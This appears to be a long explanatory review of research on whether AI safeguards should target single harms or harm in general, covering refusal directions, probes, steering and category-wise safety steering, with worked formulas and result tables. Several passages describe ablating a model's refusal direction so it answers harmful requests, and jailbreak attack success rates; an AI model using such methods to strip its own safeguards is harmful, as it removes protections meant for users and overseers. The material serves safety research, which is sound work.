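# Should AI safety interventions target specific harms or harm in general?

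## What is the choice between harm-specific and general-purpose safeguards?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write malware, encourage self-harm or produce hate speech. Developers add safeguards against such output, and can design each one for a single harm or for many. A *harm-specific intervention* targets one kind of harm, so a developer might build one filter for malware and another for hate speech. A *general-purpose intervention* is a single safeguard that the developer builds from pooled examples of many harms and applies without identifying which harm is present.

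A crime-themed video game shows why the choice matters. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) points out that characters in such a game have to talk about crime, and that a generic filter would block so many prompts that the game would be unplayable. The studio still has to keep out child abuse material. According to *Safety settings*, Google's documentation for Gemini developers, a studio writing game dialogue can allow more content that Google's filter rates as "Dangerous", but Google always blocks content that endangers children, and no customer can change that. If a single filter covered everything unsafe, loosening it to allow gunfights would also loosen it for child abuse material.

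### Harm taxonomies

A developer who wants a separate safeguard for each harm needs a harm taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories with a definition for each. Researchers often use the 14 categories of *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 333,963 questions and answers that crowdworkers labeled for safety. Another common reference is the list of 12 hazards that the industry association MLCommons uses to grade chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines each hazard. The table matches each BeaverTails category with the closest MLCommons hazard.

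| BeaverTails category | Closest MLCommons hazard |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, offensive language | Hate |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | Hate, in part |
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | Violent crimes |
| Terrorism, organized crime | Violent crimes, in part |
| Animal abuse | Violent crimes |
| Child abuse | Violent crimes; child sexual exploitation |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | Nonviolent crimes |
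| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | Nonviolent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Privacy violation | Privacy |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | Sexual content |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | Specialized advice, in part |
| Controversial topics, politics | None |
| Non-violent unethical behavior | None, unless it is a crime |

MLCommons has hazard categories for defamation and intellectual property, which have no counterpart among the 14. Neither list has a separate entry for malware, and MLCommons puts hacking under nonviolent crimes.

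These boundaries are conventions. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) audited 17 taxonomies with 174 categories in total. Microsoft's Azure filter has four categories, while Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, has 14. Meta lists child abuse as a form of violence and Microsoft lists it under sexual content, so a "violence" safeguard covers it at Meta but not at Microsoft. Categories also overlap within a single list. In BeaverTails, the labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408, which means annotators often gave both to the same answer.

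What counts as unsafe depends on who is deciding. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a commercial-style guard model, says that the model's taxonomy "encodes one deployment policy" and makes no claim about harm in general. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), people labeled the same images under five written policies, and the share labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the loosest policy to 59% under the strictest. The researchers made the two extreme policies deliberately odd, so real platforms probably differ by less. The MLCommons standard allows for some of this variation. It classes sexual content and specialized advice as "contextual" hazards, which an operator may switch off, and it allows characters in a story to say things that the chatbot may not say in its own voice.

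Somebody still has to choose which harms a general-purpose intervention covers. People also don't fully agree on whether something is safe or unsafe. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on this 81.68% of the time.

### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

Some safeguards work on a model's input or output text, and others work on its internal state. A model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers, and researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

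A toy model with two numbers per activation can illustrate the methods. Suppose the average activation is (1, 1) for harmless prompts, (3, 2) for malware requests, and (3, 0) for hate speech requests. Both kinds of harmful request have a higher first number than harmless prompts, so the first axis is a *direction*, a vector along which some property (here harmfulness) varies.

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. If H is a set of harmful prompts, S a set of harmless ones, and h(x) the activation for prompt x, the *difference-in-means vector* is

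v = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over x in H − (1/|S|) Σ h(x) over x in S

In the toy model, this gives (2, 1) for malware and (2, −1) for hate speech. Pooling equal numbers of malware and hate speech prompts gives (2, 0), the *shared part* of both vectors. The remainder is each vector's *category part*, (0, 1) for malware and (0, −1) for hate speech. The pooled vector depends on the mix of prompts, so with nine malware prompts for every hate speech prompt, it becomes (2, 0.8) and leans toward malware.

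*Cosine similarity* measures how far two vectors point the same way, regardless of length:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The malware and hate speech vectors above have a cosine similarity of 3/5, or 0.6.

*Steering* means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives the standard formula,

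h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Adding (2, 0) with α = −1 to the malware activation (3, 2) yields (1, 2), which matches harmless prompts on the first axis and still differs on the second. (Ghosh and colleagues in *SafeSteer* subtract the unsafe average from the safe one, so that a positive α pushes toward safety.)

*Ablation* removes a direction from the activation altogether:

h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v

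Ablating the direction of v = (2, 0) from (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). Researchers use ablation mostly to test whether a behaviour depends on a direction, which it does if removing the direction also removes the behaviour.

A *probe* is a small classifier that usually computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. In the toy model, a probe that fires when the first number exceeds 2 catches both malware and hate speech, while one that fires when the second number exceeds 1.5 catches only malware. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed their input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts this with running another language model over the full text.

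A *guard classifier* is a separate language model that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, often with a category. Llama Guard, for example, can label a reply as unsafe and assign it to the category "Hate".

*Unlearning* changes the model itself through further training, so that it loses specific knowledge or stops giving certain responses. For example, a developer might want a model to fail questions about making a virus more dangerous but still be able to explain how vaccines work.

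### Data, trigger and action

For any of these tools, the developer decides which data to build it from, what triggers it, and what it does once triggered. Each of these decisions can separately be specific to one harm category or general.

Conditional activation steering, a method that Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed, mixes the two. Their rule for hate speech uses two vectors. The *condition vector* c detects the topic, and they built it by contrasting 700 hate speech prompts with 3,500 prompts on other subjects. The *behavior vector* v makes the model refuse. It has nothing to do with hate speech: they took 100 everyday instructions, attached typical refusing and complying openings to each, and extracted the direction that separates refusal from compliance. (For both vectors they used principal component analysis,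 which finds the axis of greatest variation, in place of a plain difference in means.) At run time the formula is

h′ = h + f · αv

where f is 1 if the activation lines up with c closely enough to pass a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. So the trigger is specific to hate speech, while the action is a general refusal built from data with no harm category in it. The same v serves for a rule about crime planning or sexual content; only c changes.

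A developer can also make a model refuse every request that doesn't match a condition. Lee and colleagues did this with a condition for one permitted subject. The model refused requests about gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which they had used in building the vectors. The approach worked less well when the permitted subject was close in meaning to the others.

Guard classifiers can have the opposite mixture, with general training data and a trigger as specific as the operator makes it. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Ant Group trained on more than 80 types of risk. The operator supplies written rules at run time, and the model flags only what breaks one of them. It may therefore label a risk safe if no active rule covers it.

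The choice of action is easy to overlook because most safeguards simply block or refuse. *SafeSteer* instead aims for a harmless answer that stays on topic, using a different vector for each category of harm. This approach, called category-wise steering, was tried earlier in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024). Egal and Taskin describe a case where blocking is the wrong response, in which a child mentions to a chatbot that an adult at home is hurting her. Every classifier they audited produces a flag meant to block, filter or refuse, but suppressing the child's message would leave her worse off. Even with a general detector, somebody has to decide how the system should respond to this particular harm.

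### Four measures for comparing safeguards

The obvious measure is how much harm the safeguard prevents in its target category. Researchers usually report the *harmful rate*, the share of test prompts that yield harmful output, before and after. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for steering methods, adjust for how much room there was to improve. If y is the score before steering and y′ the score after, with 1 as a perfect score, then

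effectiveness = (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

A model that goes from 80% safe answers to 90% has closed half of the remaining gap and scores 0.5.

The safeguard may also raise or lower the harmful rate in other categories. Researchers check for this by testing on a *held-out category*, one they kept out of the training data. Siu and colleagues measure such side effects as *entanglement*, the square root of the average squared change across everything they did not target. Squaring discards the sign, so a 10-point gain and a 10-point loss count the same. That suits a study of unintended effects, but the choice between specific and general safeguards depends on whether other categories improve or worsen, so the individual changes matter more than the combined score.

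The third measure is *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues added their refusal vector unconditionally, models refused harmful and harmless prompts alike, so a refusal rate on harmful prompts is not enough by itself. When they applied it conditionally, using a condition vector built from 45 pooled harm categories, the open model Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Those harmless prompts were everyday instructions, which make an easy test. A harder test uses what *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) calls boundary prompts, which resemble a harmful request in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

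The last measure is loss of ordinary ability, meaning whether the model still reasons, follows instructions and writes coherent text. The harmful rate doesn't capture this loss, because a model that produces only gibberish would have a harmful rate of zero. In one *SafeSteer* experiment, steering Llama 3 8B cut unsafe answers to adult-content questions from 87.5% to zero, but the coherence score fell from 2.452 to 1.443. When the experimenters took their safe examples from general instructions instead, unsafe answers again fell to zero and coherence rose.

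### The argument for each side

The argument for harm-specific interventions is that harms differ in how bad they are and in who may legitimately ask about them. A novelist may need to depict violence, a clinic needs to discuss self-harm frankly, and nobody needs child abuse material, so a single threshold will be too strict for some uses and too loose for others. Separate safeguards let a developer set each threshold and fix one safeguard without changing the rest. They may also be more precise. In image generation, *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports that separate vectors for each category suppressed unsafe images more selectively than one global vector. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, found that detailed written principles gave finer control over particular harms than a single broad one. Specific categories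 can also help a safeguard cover more kinds of harmful requests. *HaloGuard 1.0*, an open constitutional classifier (a guard trained on examples that a model generates from written rules), relies on a fine-grained taxonomy because a broad instruction to generate harmful prompts tends to produce a few stock cases.

One argument for general-purpose safeguards is that a list of harms covers only what its writers thought of. MLCommons acknowledged this about its own early taxonomy in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), and expected to revise it often. Real requests can also fit more than one category, and a safeguard may not need to sort them. MLCommons tells its human annotators to judge whether a response is unacceptable under any hazard, without deciding which. One mechanism is also simpler to build and maintain than a dozen that may interfere with each other.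 Kundu and colleagues provide some evidence for the general approach. They trained an assistant on roughly the single principle "do what's best for humanity", and crowdworkers judged it almost as harmless as one trained on principles that named the usual harms. This shows that a broad instruction can cover many particular harms, at least in a large model, though the result concerns training on written principles, not filters or steering. For tools that act on activations, the general approach also assumes that malware, hate speech and self-harm have enough in common inside the model for one direction or probe to pick up all of them.

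## Does a language model represent harm as one direction or many?

A safeguard that acts on activations can cover many harms at once only if the model represents those harms similarly. The best-known evidence that models do this comes from research on refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from four datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. At every layer, they computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. They then kept the single difference vector that controlled refusal best.

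Ablating that one direction made the models answer many harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Refusal in these models therefore depends heavily on one direction. The experiment couldn't show whether the models represent harm itself as one direction, because the researchers pooled all the harms before averaging. That method produces a single vector no matter how much malware and hate speech differ.

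### More than one direction for refusal

Later work found that refusal also has more than one direction. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* examined how safety training shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B, and found a dominant refusal direction alongside several smaller ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal more likely and ablating it removed refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

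They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A *cone* with basis vectors b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero

and the search required every r in the cone to control refusal. It found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Some vectors in the cone lost their effect as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in small models.

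Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that one direction accounted for most refusal in the smaller Qwen 3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The Qwen 3 models are newer and write out long reasoning before they answer, which may also matter.

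None of this shows that each harm has its own direction. A five-dimensional cone means that a model's refusals can be switched on or off in several ways, but the dimensions don't necessarily correspond to different harms, such as malware and hate speech. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimized all their vectors toward the same target responses, which they note may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

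### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a bigger revision in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by distinguishing harmfulness from refusal, which the early work had treated as one thing. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing tokens. They then looked at the model's mistakes, meaning harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

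At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful prompts that the model accepted lay close to those for other harmful prompts, but at the end of the whole prompt they lay close to those for other accepted prompts. The activation at the first position therefore tracks harmfulness, while the activation at the second tracks whether the model will accept the prompt. Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two resulting directions in Llama 2.

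Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two by refusal rates alone. They designed a test in which the directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a harmless request, such as making a cake, could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

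The word "No" is also a typical refusal word. A reader of the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* asked whether the refusal direction produces refusal or just words typical of it. The researchers replied that its effect may indeed be shallow, in that it directly elicits refusal words. That interpretation weakens the claim that the direction encodes a decision to decline, but not the finding that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separate.

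Newer work also finds little similarity between the harm and refusal directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found only weak similarity in conversations where a user works toward a harmful request over several messages.

The separation matters here because, according to the same summary, the refusal direction changes less between kinds of risk than the harmfulness direction does. If that holds widely, one refusal vector can work for many harms, but a detector may need to account for each one. Conditional activation steering already works this way, using a separate condition vector for each topic and one behavior vector for all of them.

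### How much different harms share

Let mᵢ be the average activation for harm category i, and b the average for harmless prompts. The difference-in-means vector for the category is vᵢ = mᵢ − b, and it splits into two parts:

vᵢ = g + sᵢ

As in the toy model of the previous section, the shared part g is the average of all the category vectors, and the category part sᵢ is whatever remains. With many categories and vectors of equal length, the average cosine between two categories is approximately

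|g|² / (|g|² + |s|²)

where |s| is the typical length of a category part. A cosine of 0.5 means that the two parts are equally long. At 0.95 the shared part is more than four times as long as the category part, and a general-purpose vector would lose little by ignoring categories.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that different harms share a large part of their representation. Shah, Angeline and colleagues trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, each for a narrow kind of harm such as employment scams, weapons or racial hate. Each probe learned to separate 10 prompts about its kind of harm from 10 harmless Alpaca prompts. A linear probe's weights form a vector, so the experiment gave 55 vectors to compare.

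To count how many dimensions the vectors really occupy, they computed the *effective rank*:

K = min { m : (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ }

The σ values are singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends along each of its main axes, from longest to shortest. Here n is 55, the number of kinds of harm, and τ is the share of the total, or "energy", that the chosen axes must account for. In every layer except the second-to-last, one axis was enough to reach a τ of 0.95 (K = 1), which means the 55 kinds of harm gave nearly the same vector.

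However, the probes' average accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts from the same datasets to 0.65 on new data, where guessing would score 0.5. The new data should have been fairly easy, since the harmless half consisted of school mathematics problems. The words that triggered the probes most strongly also raise doubts about whether the probes detect harm. The lists of top ten words for "weapon" and "data theft", taken from different layers, have nine words in common, among them "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". Two probes could agree closely without detecting harm if both detect something else that sets one dataset apart from another.

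Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were also accurate, so a single direction doesn't hold all the information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The new probes' directions were again nearly one-dimensional as a set, though only at a lower threshold of 84% of the energy.

They then changed the model's activations to see what would happen to its answers:

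| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers to 100 harmful prompts | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Ablating all 55 directions | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Ablating the dominant direction | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Ablation changed the outcome for about 2% of prompts. Steering along the dominant direction had a much larger effect. At its best setting it brought the share of safe answers to 1.00, and it cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, from 0.94 to 0.50. In Qwen 2 7B, steering reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them.

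One vector can therefore protect against a mixed set of harmful prompts, but how it does so is less clear. The classifier that graded the answers detects harmful content, so a refusal and a harmless answer both pass. The top axis of a set of vectors also has no natural sign, so the steering could have made the model represent requests as less harmful, or as more harmful and thus more likely to trigger a refusal.

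Maruyama and Pace reached a different conclusion in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, using difference-in-means vectors. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved throughout training. They used 39 of these checkpoints, seven BeaverTails categories with 1,000 training prompts each, and one fixed set of Alpaca prompts as the baseline. An accompanying page, *Harmfulness Score vs Deviation*, plots how far each category lies along the general harm direction and how far it is from that line. If the categories differed only in degree of harm, they would all be on the line.

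The harm categories did not merge at any stage of training. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, violence, and non-violent crime formed a fairly tight cluster, privacy violation stood apart, and hate speech and discrimination fell in between. Training the model to follow instructions moved privacy violation and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm.

Much of this pattern existed before training. At the first checkpoint, when the weights were random, the categories showed a similar arrangement, and their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. An untrained model has no concept of privacy, so the separation must come from the prompts' vocabulary and sentence structure. Rewording the test prompts lowered early checkpoints' scores in some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. A stricter test used harmless prompts made by replacing only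 the harmful content in harmful ones. On this test, the untrained model scored near chance, and scores rose with training. OLMo therefore does learn something about harm, but the similarities between category vectors reflect both this learning and features of the datasets.

### The shared-baseline problem

Both studies compared every harm with the same kind of harmless prompt, which alone can make unrelated categories look related. The following calculation doesn't come from any of the studies.

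Suppose that the average activations for malware (m₁), hate speech (m₂) and harmless prompts (b) have nothing to do with one another. Measured from the overall mean of the model's activations, each lies at the same distance r, and all three are at right angles, as unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions very nearly are. Then

(m₁ − b)·(m₂ − b) = m₁·m₂ − m₁·b − b·m₂ + b·b = r²

|m₁ − b|² = |m₂ − b|² = 2r²

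cos(v₁, v₂) = r² / 2r² = 0.5

The three averages form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between two sides is 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. The calculation doesn't depend on the prompts being about harm, so prompts about cooking and gardening would give the same result.

If m̄ is the mean of all the harm averages, then the shared part is g = m̄ − b and each category part is sᵢ = mᵢ − m̄, so the harmless prompts affect only the shared part. A researcher who picks an unusual harmless set gets a longer shared part and higher cosines, although the model hasn't changed. Unrelated categories have a cosine of 0.8 if the harmless average lies twice as far from m̄ as the harm averages do, and 0.2 if it lies half as far.

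Small samples have the same effect. If all prompts, harmful and harmless, came from one source, their averages would differ only by chance. With equal numbers of prompts in each group, every vector would contain the chance error in b, so the expected cosine would again be about 0.5.

Published figures fall in this range. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, report typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between 11 types of refusal, most of which they measured against one harmless pool with 32 prompts per class. Unrelated types would give similar cosines, but a real common component could also produce them. The differences between pairs are more informative than the overall level, because every pair has the same baseline. One example is the distance of privacy from the other OLMo categories, although vocabulary explains part of that distance.

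The choice of baseline can greatly change how similar two concepts appear. *The Pain Axis* (2026) compared models' representations of pain with those of related concepts, using two baselines. Against a common set of neutral sentences, one pain vector had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. These figures fell to 0.08 and 0.14 against a common baseline that pooled the comparison sentences, including those about fear and negative emotion. Both sets of figures are correct, but the second leaves out most of what sets unpleasant states apart from neutral text, all of which the first includes.

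In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared two reasons for Gemma 2 9B to refuse a request: the request is harmful, or it asks the model to disclose something about itself, such as its hidden instructions. They fitted one linear classifier to separate harmful prompts from normal questions and another to separate self-disclosure prompts from the same normal questions. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

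As a check, they trained a third classifier to distinguish harmful prompts from self-disclosure prompts, leaving out the normal questions. It separated the two groups perfectly in cross-validation (training on some of the prompts and testing on the rest). Harmful prompts scored 81.2 on average and self-disclosure prompts −78.4, while normal questions fell between them at 2.9.

This confirms that the two groups occupy different regions of the activation space. It doesn't correct the 0.252 cosine for a common baseline, but such a baseline usually raises cosines, so it is unlikely to explain a low one. Two other limits matter more for choosing between specific and general safeguards. The researchers fitted each classifier to only 10 prompts per group, and self-disclosure isn't a harm category in the usual sense. Their harmful group mixed drugs, weapons, hacking and stalking, so the result doesn't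 show how those differ from one another.

A better baseline would be a separate harmless set for each category, matched by topic. Winninger's prompts come in such pairs, such as a request to hack into a government database and a request to secure one. If each category has its own harmless average, the vectors for unrelated categories have an expected cosine of 0, and much of the topic cancels out as well. Removing the topic matters for safeguards because a hate speech vector measured against everyday instructions contains whatever distinguishes talk about ethnic groups from talk about recipes, and steering with it may affect harmless discussion of the same groups. An easier control is to compute vectors for a few harmless topics against the same Alpaca baseline and check whether the harm vectors are any more alike than those.

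### Why the estimates differ so much

Effective rank and average cosine are two ways to describe the same set of vectors, so the results can be put on one scale. Take 55 vectors of equal length with the same cosine c between every pair. The largest squared singular value is 1 + 54c and the total is 55. One dimension reaches 95% of the energy only if

(1 + 54c) / 55 ≥ 0.95, which requires c ≥ 0.949

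If the cosines vary from pair to pair, their average can be slightly lower, down to about 0.90, provided the vectors all point the same way along the main axis. The table gives results for other values of c. Its last column compares the distance between two harm categories with the distance from either one to the harmless average, assuming each vector is a difference in means.

| Cosine between every pair | Energy in one dimension | Effective rank at 95% | Relative distance between two harms |
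|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 53 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 42 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 28 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 1 | 0.32 |

Cosines of about 0.5 would therefore correspond to an effective rank of around 50, whereas Shah and colleagues found a rank of 1. Effective rank is sensitive to small changes in similarity. In the table, it falls from 28 to 1 as similarity rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Even so, the gap between 0.5 and 0.95 is too wide for the choice of measure to explain.

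The most likely cause is the difference between probes and averages. A difference in means keeps everything that distinguishes two sets of prompts, including their topic, while a probe needs only enough information to tell them apart. If one cue separates all 55 kinds of harm from Alpaca, every probe can rely on that cue and ignore the topic, and the 55 vectors will be nearly identical. The cue might be harmfulness or the phrasing of the dataset's questions. The fall in accuracy on new data suggests that phrasing played some part. The method can matter even when the data is the same. Khindkar and Povarova's classifier and difference-in-means vector had a cosine of only 0.68, an angle of 47 degrees, on the same harmful and normal prompts.

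The layer matters at least as much. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for self-harm at every layer of four models. Directions from neighboring layers were close, with cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but directions from the first and last thirds of the network had cosine similarities of 0.14 to 0.38. The directions for one harm category can therefore differ more across layers than the directions for two refusal types typically differ within a single layer.

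Different harms also become detectable at different layers of a model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the signal for violence emerged on average around layer 9 and the signal for social stereotypes around layer 19. Comparing the two at layer 12 would therefore mean comparing a well-formed representation of violence with a barely formed one of stereotypes. The paper also concludes that a single direction isn't enough to capture stereotypes, which are diffuse and depend on culture.

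Shah and colleagues read the output of the model's attention component, one of the parts that feed into each layer's running total, but the OLMo and refusal studies read the total itself. Shah and colleagues also trained on all tokens of a prompt, while Joad and colleagues used one token just before the reply. According to Zhao and colleagues, that late token reflects refusal more than harmfulness, so the studies of refusal types and of the 55 kinds of harm may have measured different things.

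Finally, a direction estimated from ten prompts per class in a 4,096-dimensional space depends heavily on chance, because many different directions separate 20 points perfectly. The OLMo vectors use 1,000 prompts per category, so they estimate the category averages much more accurately. That makes them the best evidence here on how harms relate to one another, although a larger sample doesn't remove the effects of vocabulary or the common baseline. They support a shared part and real category-specific parts in the harm directions, but they don't establish the ratio between the two.

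### What similarity can show without an intervention

The cosine between two harm vectors does predict how adding one affects a linear probe for the other. If a probe scores activations along vᵢ, adding αvⱼ at that layer changes the score by exactly α(vᵢ·vⱼ), which is proportional to the cosine. Two harm vectors of similar length with a cosine of 0.95 will therefore move each other's probes almost as much as their own. This is useful for a safeguard that only reads activations at one layer.

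The model's answers won't necessarily change in the same proportion, because later layers transform the activations in ways that don't preserve angles. Wollschläger and colleagues demonstrated this with two refusal directions at right angles, which are usually assumed to be independent. Ablating either direction left the other unchanged at the layer of the ablation but weakened it in later layers.

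They therefore proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other just as strongly present in the activations at every layer. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these together suppressed refusal further, as expected if they belong to separate mechanisms.

Two directions with low similarity can also both detect harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) extracted harm directions by different methods and found that some were almost at right angles to each other. Each still detected harm very well when tested on activations gathered by the other method, with scores between 0.91 and 0.99. A large angle between two directions therefore doesn't show that the model has two unrelated representations of harm.

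Switching off parts of a model can show whether it uses separate mechanisms for different kinds of refusal, which the angles between directions can't. Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features, and switched off the 250 features most closely tied to each reason for refusing. Without the features for harm, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 55%, while refusals of self-disclosure prompts stayed at 100%. Without the features for self-disclosure, refusals of those prompts fell to 35%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only to 95%. This is direct evidence of partly separate mechanisms, although it rests on at most 20 test prompts per group. The mechanisms were less separate in a late layer, where switching off the harm features began to affect self-disclosure prompts as well. For different categories of harm,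 the closest comparable evidence is the image-generation study in the previous section, which favored separate vectors.

Whether an intervention adds or subtracts a direction can also matter. When Maruyama and Pace added harm directions to the finished OLMo model, its refusal rate rose from about 31% to nearly 100% in some cases. Subtracting the same directions lowered it only modestly. Cosine similarity can't show this asymmetry, because reversing a vector only flips the sign of the cosine.

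## Does a steering vector made for one harm work better than a general one?

It depends on what the vector is for. A general vector has worked about as well as specific ones at making a model refuse, in the few experiments that allow a comparison. For changing what the output contains, specific vectors have shown an advantage in image generation, provided the harm has been identified. The research that introduced harm-specific steering for text did not compare it with a general vector.

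### How category-wise steering works

*Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Ghosh et al., 2024) introduced category-wise steering as an alternative to refusal. In one example, when a user asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered Llama 2 model suggested killing the opponent, while the steered model recommended fighting fairly.

For each harm category and layer, the researchers compute a difference-in-means vector pointing from unsafe texts in that category toward safe texts. They use activations from the model's attention component, averaged over all tokens of each text.

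The choice of safe texts matters. One of the datasets, CatQA, has 50 harmful questions in each of 11 categories but no harmless ones, so the researchers had GPT-4 turn each question into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. For example, a question about ways to commit medical billing fraud became one about ways to prevent it. The two versions share a topic, so most of the topic should cancel out in the subtraction.

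The researchers can also *prune* the harmful and harmless pairs by computing the difference for each pair and keeping only the half with the longest difference vectors. A short vector suggests that the model barely separates the harm from the topic, so that pair would add mostly noise. Pruning lowered the unsafe rate in all three categories that Ghosh and colleagues tried, in both models.

Finally, the researchers scale the vector by a multiplier, which sets its strength, and add it at every token. They add it at the layer it came from, because different layers represent different things. The models have 32 layers, and most of the results come from layer 14. The multiplier was 0.5 in some experiments and 1 in others. At multipliers above 1, the helpfulness of answers to child abuse prompts dropped sharply.

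In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which category each test prompt belonged to and applied the matching vector. A deployed system would have to identify the category first.

### Results on harmful questions

*A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the *SafeSteer* preprint. It tested three CatQA categories with two kinds of harmless data. In the table, "matched" means the GPT-4 rewrites and "everyday" means Alpaca instructions on many topics. GPT-4 judged whether answers were unsafe. A reward model trained to predict human ratings scored helpfulness and coherence on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 4.

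| Model and harm | Harmless data | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, adult content | Matched | 70% → 60% | 0.57 → 0.51 | 2.19 → 2.16 |
| | Everyday | 70% → 60% | 0.57 → 0.41 | 2.16 → 2.10 |
| Llama 2 7B, hate and violence | Matched | 80% → 65% | 0.66 → 0.28 | 2.21 → 2.12 |
| | Everyday | 80% → 0% | 0.66 → 0.73 | 2.29 → 1.97 |
| Llama 2 7B, physical harm | Matched | 80% → 55% | 0.78 → 0.69 | 2.41 → 2.31 |
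| | Everyday | 80% → 0% | 0.78 → 0.93 | 2.29 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, adult content | Matched | 87.5% → 0% | 0.54 → 0.65 | 2.45 → 1.44 |
| | Everyday | 87.5% → 0% | 0.87 → 1.00 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Llama 3 8B, hate and violence | Matched | 92.5% → 0% | 0.96 → 0.52 | 2.97 → 1.87 |
| | Everyday | 92.5% → 0% | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
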